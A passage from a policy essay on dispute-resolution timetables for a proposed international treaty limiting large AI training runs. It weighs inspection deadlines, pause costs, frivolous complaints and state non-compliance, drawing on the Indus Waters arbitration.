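State A's 4,096 chips perform about 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day at 40 per cent utilisation, so a run there would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP early on its eighth day. If the rival complained at the end of the third day, the draft's five-day rule would make State A's explanation due at the end of the eighth, after the run had passed the limit. Under the ten-day rule for chemical weapons, State A could finish a ten-day run and still have three days left to reply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even five days may be too long.

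The timetable below is an illustration and does not come from any draft. It assumes that the treaty has inspectors and experts on call.

| Time after the complaint | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | State A preserves its logs, checkpoints and meter readings, and sends the secretariat their hashes | Automatic if the complaint names a site and gives evidence |
| 24 hours | Inspectors copy the records, and State A pauses the run for up to 21 days | Three experts on call, using the treaty's standard of proof for a pause |
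| Day 5 | State A submits its explanation | State A |
| Day 8 | Provisional finding, with a range | The expert panel |
| Day 15 | Final finding, after both governments comment and a separate team repeats the calculation | The panel, which must answer any dissent |
| Day 18 | The finding stands unless two-thirds of the voting members reject it | The political body, without the accuser and the accused |
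| Day 21 | The pause ends unless the political body extends it or orders another response | The political body |

The steps that are easiest to reverse come first. After a pause, for example, the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint.

The review of the provisional finding takes a week, and a shorter one would catch fewer mistakes. If the provisional finding were wrong in one case in ten and the separate team caught 70 per cent of those errors, the final finding would be wrong in three cases in a hundred. With the run already paused, that improvement probably justifies a week's delay. State B's case would need a longer timetable, because biologists cannot write and run new tests in eight days.

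A false alarm would still be costly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100s cost about $500,000, so State A's chips would cost about $128 million. If their value is spread over four years, leaving them idle for 21 days would waste about $1.8 million. At a site with 100,000 chips, the loss would be about $45 million. The developer could use the chips to serve customers during the pause, but it would still fall three weeks behind its competitors.

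A rival might therefore complain just to cause delay. Both drafts allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each led to a 21-day pause and the pauses ran consecutively, they would total 420 days. The treaty should separately cap the total length of pauses and require stronger evidence from a government whose earlier complaints have failed.

No dispute procedure would be fast enough for the largest sites. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, before inspectors arrived. At those sites, the treaty would have to rely on approval before the run and on physical limits, such as slow connections between groups of chips.

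### If the losing state says no

State A might reject the finding and refuse to take part, as India did. The experts could continue without State A, but they would have to test the accuser's evidence more carefully. In India's absence, the court of arbitration consulted records of India's earlier positions, ordered Pakistan to produce documents and questioned Pakistan's lawyers. A panel under an AI treaty would find it harder to test the evidence unless inspectors had copied State A's logs before it withdrew.

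The treaty could also attach consequences that do not need the loser's cooperation. Other members could stop selling chips to State A or refuse to approve its next declared run. These measures would hurt some states much more than others. Pakistan's former Indus commissioner, Jamaat Ali Shah, told Bhutta that international lenders could pressure India over its dams, but India is paying for them itself. A government that makes its own advanced chips could likewise ignore an export ban.

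A binding finding would not force such a government to obey, but it would give the other members an agreed fact to base their response on and prevent State A from demanding a new inquiry each time it disliked the answer. The experts should let State A rejoin at any stage, as Lino has done with India, since a later government may want to settle the dispute. The treaty should also keep a case open after a state withdraws. Otherwise State A could respond to a complaint by leaving the treaty, then finish training the model while lawyers argued about whether the state was still a member.
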